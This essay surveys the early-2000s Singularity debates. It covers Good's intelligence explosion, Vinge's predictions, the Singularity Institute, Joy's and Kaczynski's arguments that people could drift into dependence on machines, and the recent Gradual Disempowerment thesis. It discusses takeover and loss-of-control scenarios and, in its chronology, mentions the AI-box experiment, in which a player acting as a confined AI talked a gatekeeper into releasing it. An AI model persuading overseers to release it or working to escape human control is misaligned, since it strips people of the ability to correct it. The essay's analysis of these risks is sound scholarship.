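# Does Technology Serve or Control People, and Could an Intelligence Explosion Be Steered? The Singularity Debates of the Early 2000s

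## What was the Singularity debate of the early 2000s?

The Singularity debate was an argument about the future of technology that ran from about 1998 to 2009, mostly on mailing lists, websites and the pages of a few magazines. Its participants were programmers, scientists, science-fiction writers and philosophers. Most of them used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which someone creates an intelligence greater than the human. They disagreed about how soon it would come and whether anyone should welcome it. Two questions underlay most of their disputes: whether people still direct the course of technology or have begun to follow it, and whether a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence could be steered to benefit people once it was under way.

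Both questions are about control, but answering one does not settle the other. People could lose control of technology without any machine being smarter than a person. Competition between firms or armies may push each of them to adopt machines that none would have chosen, or a mindless device that copies itself may spread too far for anyone to recall it. It is also possible in principle for a machine far more intelligent than its makers to remain under their control, if they gave it aims they endorse and it kept them, though whether anyone could build such a machine is a hard technical question. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was warning of self-copying technologies that could do damage without superior intelligence. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, was setting out to build a superior intelligence and make it benevolent.

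### The intelligence explosion, the Singularity and superintelligence

The central idea of the debate dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within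 the twentieth century. It would be the last invention that people need ever make, he added, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its lasting name. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this point the Singularity, after which progress would be so much faster that people would have to discard their old models of the world. He listed four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and a biological improvement of the brain. He used the term intelligence amplification for the routes that improve people rather than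 build a separate mind. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of late 2026.

In the abstract, Vinge asked whether such progress could be avoided and, if not, whether events could "be guided so that we may survive". He was close to a determinist about whether the Singularity would come, but cautiously believed that people could steer how it came. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. But people set the process off, and he thought they had some freedom to choose its "initial conditions", much as a small push can start an avalanche. He admitted that nobody might know which push was the right one.

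Good's description of his machine and Vinge's phrase "greater than human" don't specify how much greater the intelligence must be, or at what. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a stricter term in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to good judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious, but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Although these can do things that no individual can, they perform far worse than one brain in many respects, such as holding a real-time conversation.

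That exclusion was open to dispute. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the mailing-list discussions, argued in 1998 that large firms already were superintelligences, since they produce aircraft and software that no single person fully understands. By his definition, people have long lived with superintelligence and the Singularity is nothing new. Bostrom's usage is more convenient here because it separates the question of whether institutions and markets have escaped human direction from the question of what a superior mind would do.

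### Three meanings of one word

In December 1999 Michael Swaine wrote in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, that the Singularity meant rapid technical change and the resulting failure of prediction. Yudkowsky objected in a letter to the editor, *The True Name of the Singularity* (2000), which traced how the word's meaning had changed. Mathematicians first used it for a function that goes to infinity. Physicists then applied it to the centre of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite and their models fail. Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for people's inability to predict minds greater than their own.

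The debate then returned to infinities. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years, and that the computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, then three. All these intervals, including the first, add up to four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite at a definite date. Yudkowsky said that he and others had speculated along these lines half-seriously. Meanwhile, other people were collecting any graph that rose steeply. World population, for instance, fitted a curve that reached infinity in 2029. This had nothing to do with intelligence, but the curve looked enough like a Singularity that people confused the two.

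The letter is persuasive as a plea for clear usage but less so as history. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with first using the word about the future, but Vinge himself had quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of an earlier use, in a conversation where John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, without any superhuman intellect, in which case Swaine's meaning was the older one.

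In a September 2007 post on the Singularity Institute's blog, which now appears under the name of MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky sorted uses of the term "Singularity" into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which can be used to date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superior mind to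 know what it would do. The third school, to which Yudkowsky himself belonged, is Good's intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

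The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who forecasts the world of 2099 by extending today's curve of computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work, which adherents of the intelligence explosion deny.

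A dispute in September 1998 shows how the confusion hindered debate. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. As he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a largely libertarian movement that favoured remaking human beings through technology. Early on, Hanson wrote in a post called *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean the world after the Singularity was "unknowable", only that it would be "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson wanted to turn to what he saw as the central issue, Vinge's claims about how fast progress would become.

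Vinge answered nine days later, reducing his point to two propositions. He wrote that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither proposition was about speed, but Vinge also listed three possibilities, which were a hard takeoff, meaning a passage to far superhuman intelligence in days or months, a soft takeoff lasting years or decades, and no Singularity at all. He wrote that if he were betting, he would put a very hard takeoff first, arising from finely distributed computer systems. Hanson gave up, writing that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept to defend, when Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. He complained that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of that concept and that Vinge was not willing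 to defend them.

So Hanson had been attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion, while Vinge defended the idea of a limit to understanding. Hanson had grounds for his reading, since Vinge had written in 1993 of an "exponential runaway" that might take no more than the blink of an eye. In a later message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge granted that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, not a singularity. He still kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change on the scale of the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, and "horizon" suggested earlier technical changes that the human mind had been able to adapt to.

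Whether people could steer the Singularity depends partly on what the word means. Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, pointed out that if it were impossible to know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well, because nobody could foresee the effects of their actions. He thought such knowledge was possible, since humans would make the first superintelligences and could influence their values. A strict belief in smooth curves also leaves little room for steering, because if the date of each invention follows from the graph, people have little to decide. An intelligence explosion leaves more room, because the initial aims of a machine that improves itself many times over could greatly affect the outcome, and its builders choose those aims, at least in principle.

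### The people and places

Kurzweil, who had made his name with reading machines for the blind, brought the subject to the general public in two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Many of the forecasts relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Joy was alarmed by this literature and published his warning in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, raised quite different objections later that year on Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's website for scientists and essayists. He argued that software was not improving in the way hardware was, and that believers in the Singularity were treating computers as a model for people.

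Several critics came from inside the movement. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, told Vinge in 1998 that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people. Hanson applied economists' evidence about growth to the same question. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accepted that superintelligent machines were coming, but he argued with Yudkowsky about how to give them good aims and wanted governments to regulate them.

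These people met in several places, online and in person. After the Extropians list, the most important was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list on superintelligent AI and threats to human survival that opened in February 2000. They could talk in person at gatherings held by the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. When Yudkowsky posted *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) to the Extropians list that May, he signed as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of Foresight, and he hoped to print it in time to take to Foresight's meeting. The circle was also open about its politics. Yudkowsky's New Year's announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* ended with a signature that included "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

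### The Singularity Institute

At first Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity quickly. In March 1999 he opened a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who regarded the Singularity as desirable and worked to bring it about. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), gave the aim as reaching it "as fast as possible", and reserved the list for specific efforts and immediate choices rather than futuristic debate. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan.

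Much of that plan was obsolete within months because he had found backers. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000. The Institute wrote on its tax return that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that its designers make benevolent and that stays benevolent as it rewrites itself. When the organisation gained charitable status in April 2001, he explained its aims in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice carried by the Foresight Institute. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI, a program able to understand and improve its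 own design. This program would become the first AI of more than human intelligence.

The Singularity Institute, a tiny organisation, planned to steer the intelligence explosion by building friendly AI first. In a 2004 appeal in *The SIAI Voice*, its staff promised that all funds would go toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, whose theory of Friendly AI had to be sufficiently complete before building could responsibly begin. Over the following decade, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Institute's mission shifted from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

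### How speculative it looked

Little in the AI of the time suggested that any of this was near. Bostrom reported in 1998 that the standard way of training neural networks worked for up to a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly beyond that. The best-known alternative, CYC, was an encyclopedia of facts and rules that a team had been typing in by hand for over a decade. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, about 1/67 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain and less than 1/60,000 of Bostrom's upper bound.

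In 1998, Vinge also thought the Singularity might never come, and his second most likely outcome was that programmers would never learn to manage complexity well enough to produce it. Nine years later, the mood at the Institute's second public conference was still tentative. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) describes a keynote in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks wondered whether people were clever enough to build a general AI and suggested that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event".

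### Chronology, 1993–2009

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Vinge presents his essay on the Singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium. |
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky, aged 17, writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity". |
| 1998 | Bostrom publishes his paper on superintelligence. In September Hanson runs the discussion of Vinge's concept. |
| 1999 | Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian list. |
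| 2000 | SL4 opens in February, Joy's essay appears in April, and Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute in July. Lanier replies to the enthusiasts on Edge. |
| June 2001 | The Institute publishes Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. |
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuades a human "gatekeeper" to release him in the first AI-box experiment. |
| May 2004 | Yudkowsky publishes "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", on whose wishes a superintelligence should serve. |
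| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*. The Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. |
| 2006 | The Institute holds the first Singularity Summit. |
| September 2007 | Yudkowsky sets out the three schools. |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. |
| 2009 | Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announce Singularity University, which teaches executives and graduates about fast-growing technologies. |

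## Could people lose control to machines that never rebel?

The best-known argument in Joy's *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), is that people could lose control of their machines without any machine turning against them. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines made better decisions, until they depended on the machines too much to switch them off. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, made this argument in 1995. Joy found it quoted in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and brought it to a much larger public.

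### How the argument reached Joy

Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley who came to despise industrial civilisation, resigned and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, according to Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). He then sent two newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), and threatened more killings unless they printed it. In an extract in Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed*, he wrote that a peaceful author would probably not have found a publisher, so "we've had to kill people". The FBI advised the newspapers to print the text in the hope that someone would recognise its author. His family did, which led to his arrest. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received a life sentence and died in custody in 2023.

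Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998 and left with part of the unpublished book. That part included three paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and readers learned who had written them only when they turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bomber's actions murderous and "criminally insane". But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and he admitted seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

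A reader can take the passage's prediction seriously while rejecting the rest of the manifesto, in which Kaczynski urged the destruction of industrial society. Moen argues that Kaczynski reached that conclusion by counting only the harms of technology. Kaczynski wrote, for example, that "primitive man" could accept the risk of disease stoically, but did not recommend stoicism to people who suffer from traffic or bureaucracy. Joy wanted to keep industrial society and give up only the research he judged too dangerous.

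### The argument step by step

Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. Then either the machines make all their own decisions or people keep control of them. If the machines decide, people drift into dependence:

1. People let a machine make a decision whenever it gets better results than a person would.
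2. As society grows more complex, the decisions that keep it running become too hard for any person to make intelligently.
3. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.
4. People therefore have to accept whatever the machines decide, and the machines are in "effective control".

Kaczynski said explicitly that people would not choose to surrender power and that the machines would not seize it. He argued that people could drift into dependence on machines, even if the machines were neither malicious nor conscious. In the conversation that first alarmed Joy, the philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that robots could never be conscious, but that objection does not affect Kaczynski's argument.

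If people keep control, Kaczynski thought, the control would belong to a small elite:

1. A tiny elite controls the large systems of machines, as he believed it already did in 1995.
2. Better techniques give this elite more power over everyone else.
3. Nobody needs the labour of the majority any longer, so the majority becomes "superfluous".
4. What happens to the majority therefore depends on the character of the elite.

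Kaczynski wrote that a ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and a more humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out. He wrote most about an elite of "soft-hearted liberals", who would provide everyone with comfort, a wholesome hobby and psychological treatment for any discontent. He thought people might be happy under such care but would have the status of domestic animals.

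### Does reliance mean loss of control?

Everyone relies on other people or machines to do things they could not do themselves. An airline passenger who cannot fly still chooses the destination and can tell whether the plane has landed there. Such cases fit the definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), under which someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a machine that gets people what they want adds to their control even if they don't understand how it works. People can also lose control of details while keeping control of the things that matter more to them.

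This exposes a gap between Kaczynski's second step and his conclusion. People who can't make a decision themselves may still be able to judge its results. They lose control when they can no longer judge the results, or can no longer change their goals or the system that serves them. Results can be hard to judge. If a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the bank never finds out, because that person never gets the chance. A bank that leaves everything to the software may miss such errors, but it can discover them if it keeps a few human loan officers or lends to some rejected applicants as a test.

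Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without machines gaining it, contrary to another of Kaczynski's assumptions. Disruption is enough, and AI far below superintelligence can cause it. If the software that runs a hospital's supplies fails, the hospital loses control of its supplies and nobody else gains it.

### A power grid handed over in stages

Kaczynski's third step, in which people can no longer switch the machines off, depends on what people do after they hand over a decision. In his older example of this process, as Moen summarises it, cars were a useful option at first, but cities then grew in ways that made walking difficult, which pushed more people into buying cars.

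An imaginary electricity grid shows more precisely when people can no longer take back control. In the first stage, software forecasts demand and recommends which power stations to run, but engineers decide. They could stop using the software tomorrow and would pay somewhat more for fuel.

In the second stage, the software gives the orders and the engineers can overrule it. They seldom do, because it is usually right and an engineer who wrongly overrules it has to explain the extra cost. People have now handed over the decision, but they could take it back within days because the engineers still know how to do the work.

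In the third stage, the company stops paying for a skill it hardly uses. Suppose a crew able to run the grid by hand costs $20 million a year and has a 1% chance of being needed in any year. If a failure without the crew would cost the company $1 billion, the crew saves it an average of $10 million a year, so the company lets the crew go. If the same failure would cost customers another $5 billion, the crew was worth $60 million a year to the company and its customers combined, three times its cost. Once the engineers have retired, returning to manual operation would take years of training.

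In the fourth stage the grid itself changes. Households connect millions of solar panels, batteries and car chargers, and the software balances them second by second. The company closes spare power stations because the software can manage with a smaller reserve. Even a well-trained crew could not run this grid. Switching off the software would now cause a blackout, and the company would have to rebuild the network to return to manual control.

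So people could still reverse the handover when the software took over the decision. They lost that option later, through a budget cut and an upgrade, and nobody would have seen either as a choice about who controls the grid. A regulator may have kept the legal right to order a shutdown throughout. This fits the account of technological lock-in in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), where lock-in often has less to do with a technology's superiority than with sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to change together.

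Even in the fourth stage, the public has not necessarily lost control. It cannot do without software, but it can replace one supplier's software with another's, perhaps a region at a time, if someone independent can measure which works better. Kaczynski considered only turning the machines off, but people usually replace a bad machine with a different one. Replacement fails if the software that runs the grid also supplies the measurements and assesses competing software, or if all the available software has the same fault. His third step therefore describes a real danger, but people can reduce it by paying for spare capacity, trained staff and independent checks. A country might well find that hard while its rivals save the money.

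### Why only two outcomes?

The passage seems to offer a choice between machines that decide everything and an elite that controls the machines. Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between, and the full manifesto, printed in The Washington Post (1995), shows that Kaczynski knew this. After the part Kurzweil quoted, Kaczynski considered a world where artificial intelligence fails but simpler machines still leave more and more unskilled people without work. He also imagined a mixture, in which machines do the essential work while people shine each other's shoes and drive each other around in taxis. He conceded that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities", but said he could think of no plausible one that was any more palatable. That is a weak reason for ruling out the rest, particularly because he found a society of craftsmen and waiters "thoroughly contemptible".

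Kaczynski's prediction about the elite also assumes that ordinary people have power only because others need their work. They may also own property, vote, or organise against a government, and members of the elite may quarrel and need allies. When Lanier raised the related fear that only the rich would benefit from new technologies, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that this would be nothing new, and that the price of a given level of performance falls exponentially, so the technologies would not stay exclusive for long. But Kaczynski had already accepted that the average man could have his own car and personal computer. He thought people would lack any say over the large systems, and cheaper computers don't give them one.

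Another problem with treating the two outcomes as alternatives is that an elite would face the same growing complexity as everyone else and have the same reasons to let machines decide. Its rule might be only a stage in the drift toward machine control. One of the main disputes about this kind of argument is now whether the elite would eventually lose control too.

### Moravec's economic version

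Joy found support for Kaczynski's argument in Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which he read at about the same time. Moravec wrote that when the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, because their metabolisms and nervous systems were slightly more effective. In a completely free market, he argued, superior robots would displace people in the same way. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up the price of all three until people could no longer afford to live.

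People survive as long as their wages, income from property and government benefits together cover the price of food, energy and housing. Robots that work better and more cheaply push wages down, and by buying land and energy they push the price of necessities up. Comparative advantage means that people would always find something to trade with more productive robots, but it does not guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

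Moravec's comparison fails because the marsupials, unlike people, owned nothing and had no government. He accepted part of this objection. He wrote that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He also wanted laws requiring the industries to be "nice". He didn't expect this to last, because he thought robots would eventually succeed humanity.

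The drift Kaczynski describes depends on people being unable to understand their machines, whereas Moravec's version would happen even if they understood them perfectly. In Moravec's version, human survival also depends on taxation, but he doesn't explain why a government would keep taxing its most productive industries to benefit people who contribute nothing to them.

### Joy's diagnosis

Joy read Kaczynski's passage as a case of unintended consequences. Overuse of antibiotics had produced resistant bacteria, and campaigns against malaria had produced DDT-resistant mosquitoes. Joy thought this happened because complex systems have many interacting parts, so a change spreads through them in ways that are hard to foresee.

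Joy then added his own warning that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR, could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying robot or microbe can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that with GNR, knowledge alone might be enough for a small group or even one person to do enormous damage. Governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons in military laboratories, while corporations were developing GNR for profit, which made these technologies harder to restrain.

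Dependence builds up slowly in useful systems, and people can limit it by keeping alternatives in working order. But a self-copying device that escapes may within days spread too far to stop, so people have to prevent the escape. Joy traced both problems to the same cause. In his account, small advances that are each sensible add up to great power and great danger, and profit, habit and competition keep the advances coming. He wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

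### "Which is to be master?"

Near the end of the essay Joy quoted Henry David Thoreau on the railways of the 1840s, "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us", and asked "Which is to be master?" The wording is Humpty Dumpty's, from *Through the Looking-Glass*. Thoreau was thinking partly of the labourers who laid the track, and wrote in *Walden* that some people have the pleasure of riding on a rail while others have the misfortune to be ridden upon. Joy's "we" puts everyone on the same side, which fits Kaczynski's scenario of people drifting into dependence on machines but not his scenario of an elite that controls the machines.

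Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers, and whose technical judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Over dinner in Los Angeles, Hillis responded to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots by telling Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was evidently at ease with the prospect, having told Kurzweil that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

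This is not a very reassuring reply to Kaczynski, because the drift is gradual too. People who have got used to one stage are unlikely to reverse it, and the contented domestic animals in his passage have also got used to their condition. But slow change gives people time to notice harm and correct it, as they have with unsafe cars and polluted rivers. Much depends on when the harm appears. A blackout in the second stage of the grid's handover would lead the company to keep its engineers, but the same blackout in the fourth stage would come too late for that.

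The worry was older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving faster than animals and that people were becoming their servants by tending them. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if people found this impossible, it would prove their servitude had already begun. This is close to Kaczynski's third step. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the search for the most efficient method in every field had come to determine people's choices, because nobody could defend a less efficient method. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described what he called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit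 the technical means they have. All three thought the loss of control was already under way, whereas Kaczynski's passage starts from machines that nobody had yet built.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the argument its most developed form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not cite Kaczynski, Moravec or Joy, but they also describe a loss of control that requires no revolt by machines and no sudden leap in their abilities. They argue that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot work without people, a reason that is less visible. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. If AI did the work, institutions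 would no longer need people, and people would lose much of their spending power.

| Premise | Kaczynski and Moravec | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines can do | Everything, better than people | Compete with people in nearly every role, after many small improvements |
| Why people hand over decisions | Machines get better results | The same, and firms or states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't |
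| Why people can't take them back | The decisions are too complex, and switching off would be suicidal | People have also lost the income and political weight they would need |
| Who gains control | The machines, or a tiny elite | Possibly no one, as institutions pursue growth or their own survival |
| How it ends | People become domestic animals, or cannot afford to live | People lose influence while staying rich, or cannot meet basic needs |

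The new account is strongest on the question Moravec developed least, which is why a government would protect people it does not need. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than states that live on taxing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI profits to behave like the oil states. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and an automated security force would remove that check. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI called a token tax, makes the same comparison with oil states and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway offers some support for acting early, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

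The paper also explains how a loss of control in one area could spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Firms and individuals that expect automation, like the company in the third stage of the grid, stop investing in human skills and so help bring automation about. In culture, harmful ideas have so far had limits because a community they ruin can no longer spread them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however badly it served people.

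The fullest criticism comes from the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts the point about culture but finds the economic case unconvincing. The essay argues that people who earn no wages can still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than half. A few people would probably hold most of the power. The essay puts the chance that everyone loses power while AI systems do as people intend at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In effect, it accepts Kaczynski's scenario of control by an elite but rejects his scenario of a drift into dependence on machines. Rob Wiblin raised the same difficulty when he interviewed one of the original paper's authors, saying that people who own all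 the AI systems would not lose income.

Defenders of the paper reply that ownership protects people only while a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot. They also cite the British monarch, who has no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power by centuries. But it helps them less than it seems to, because English kings lost their powers after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which resembles a violent takeover more than a quiet drift.

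A second disagreement is about whether leaders with good AI advisers would let themselves lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that honest advisers would warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, and that such a small group should be able to coordinate. It adds that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims might even be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent. One of the paper's authors replied in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even fully aligned advisers might not solve collective action problems. For example, states in an arms race might all send brilliant AI diplomats who compete to make commitments that rule out a settlement. He was not certain of this, and said it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone grows more intelligent together. Nobody has tested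 which is true.

Critics also doubt that people would do nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, much as Hillis might have done. But Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI in 2023. But the Luddites did not stop the power loom, and both groups had leverage because their employers still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that this leverage would disappear, so resistance would have to come early.

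Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring the decline in human influence while people can still respond to it, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support people. However, they regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries have more reason to evade the limits the more they cost. In their view, making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, since people could lose influence even if every system did as it was told. They write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

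## Does technology follow a course that nobody chooses?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to adopt AI because those that refuse will fall behind. If so, it is hard to say who decides where technology goes. Technological determinists say nobody does, because technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Their opponents, who write about the social shaping of technology, hold that markets, laws, institutions and users redirect technology as much as it changes them. In the Singularity debate, the two main arguments for inevitability came from Vinge and Kurzweil, though neither was a complete determinist. Vinge relied on rivalry between people, and Kurzweil relied on a pattern in history.

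### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that work toward the Singularity would continue even if every government in the world feared it, because a ban only lets someone else gain the advantage. Two rival states, for example, might both prefer a world without a certain machine. If only one builds it, the other falls behind. If both build it, neither gains an edge and both live with the danger. Whatever the other does, each state does better by building, so both choose to build and end up with an outcome that neither chose or wanted.

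This reasoning assumes that each state acts alone. If the two could inspect each other, and each would start building as soon as it caught the other building, neither could expect to be the only owner and both would do better to abstain. So competition explains why a ban by one country fails. Vinge and Moravec both believed that a ban by all countries would fail too, but that conclusion also requires assuming that rivals cannot check on one another.

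Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, but competition threatens that freedom as well. He considered building rules of conduct into a superhuman machine, like the laws of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He concluded that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and that competitors would favour the more dangerous version. In that case, people can choose only initial conditions that put the builders at little disadvantage.

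He also claimed the Singularity was inevitable only if it was possible. If it was not, he wrote, improvements in hardware would level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil put less weight on rivalry. He argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology is an evolutionary process. People use the methods they have to create better ones, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress speeds up. Any single method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as engineers use up its potential. They then switch to another method, which starts a new S-curve, and the successive curves add up to exponential growth.

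Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, plotted by how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The formula he fitted to them gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. He also found that the doubling time for computing power per dollar had shrunk from three years before 1950 to two years and then to one. Over the century, engineers changed methods four times, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law, which applies to integrated circuits, is the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

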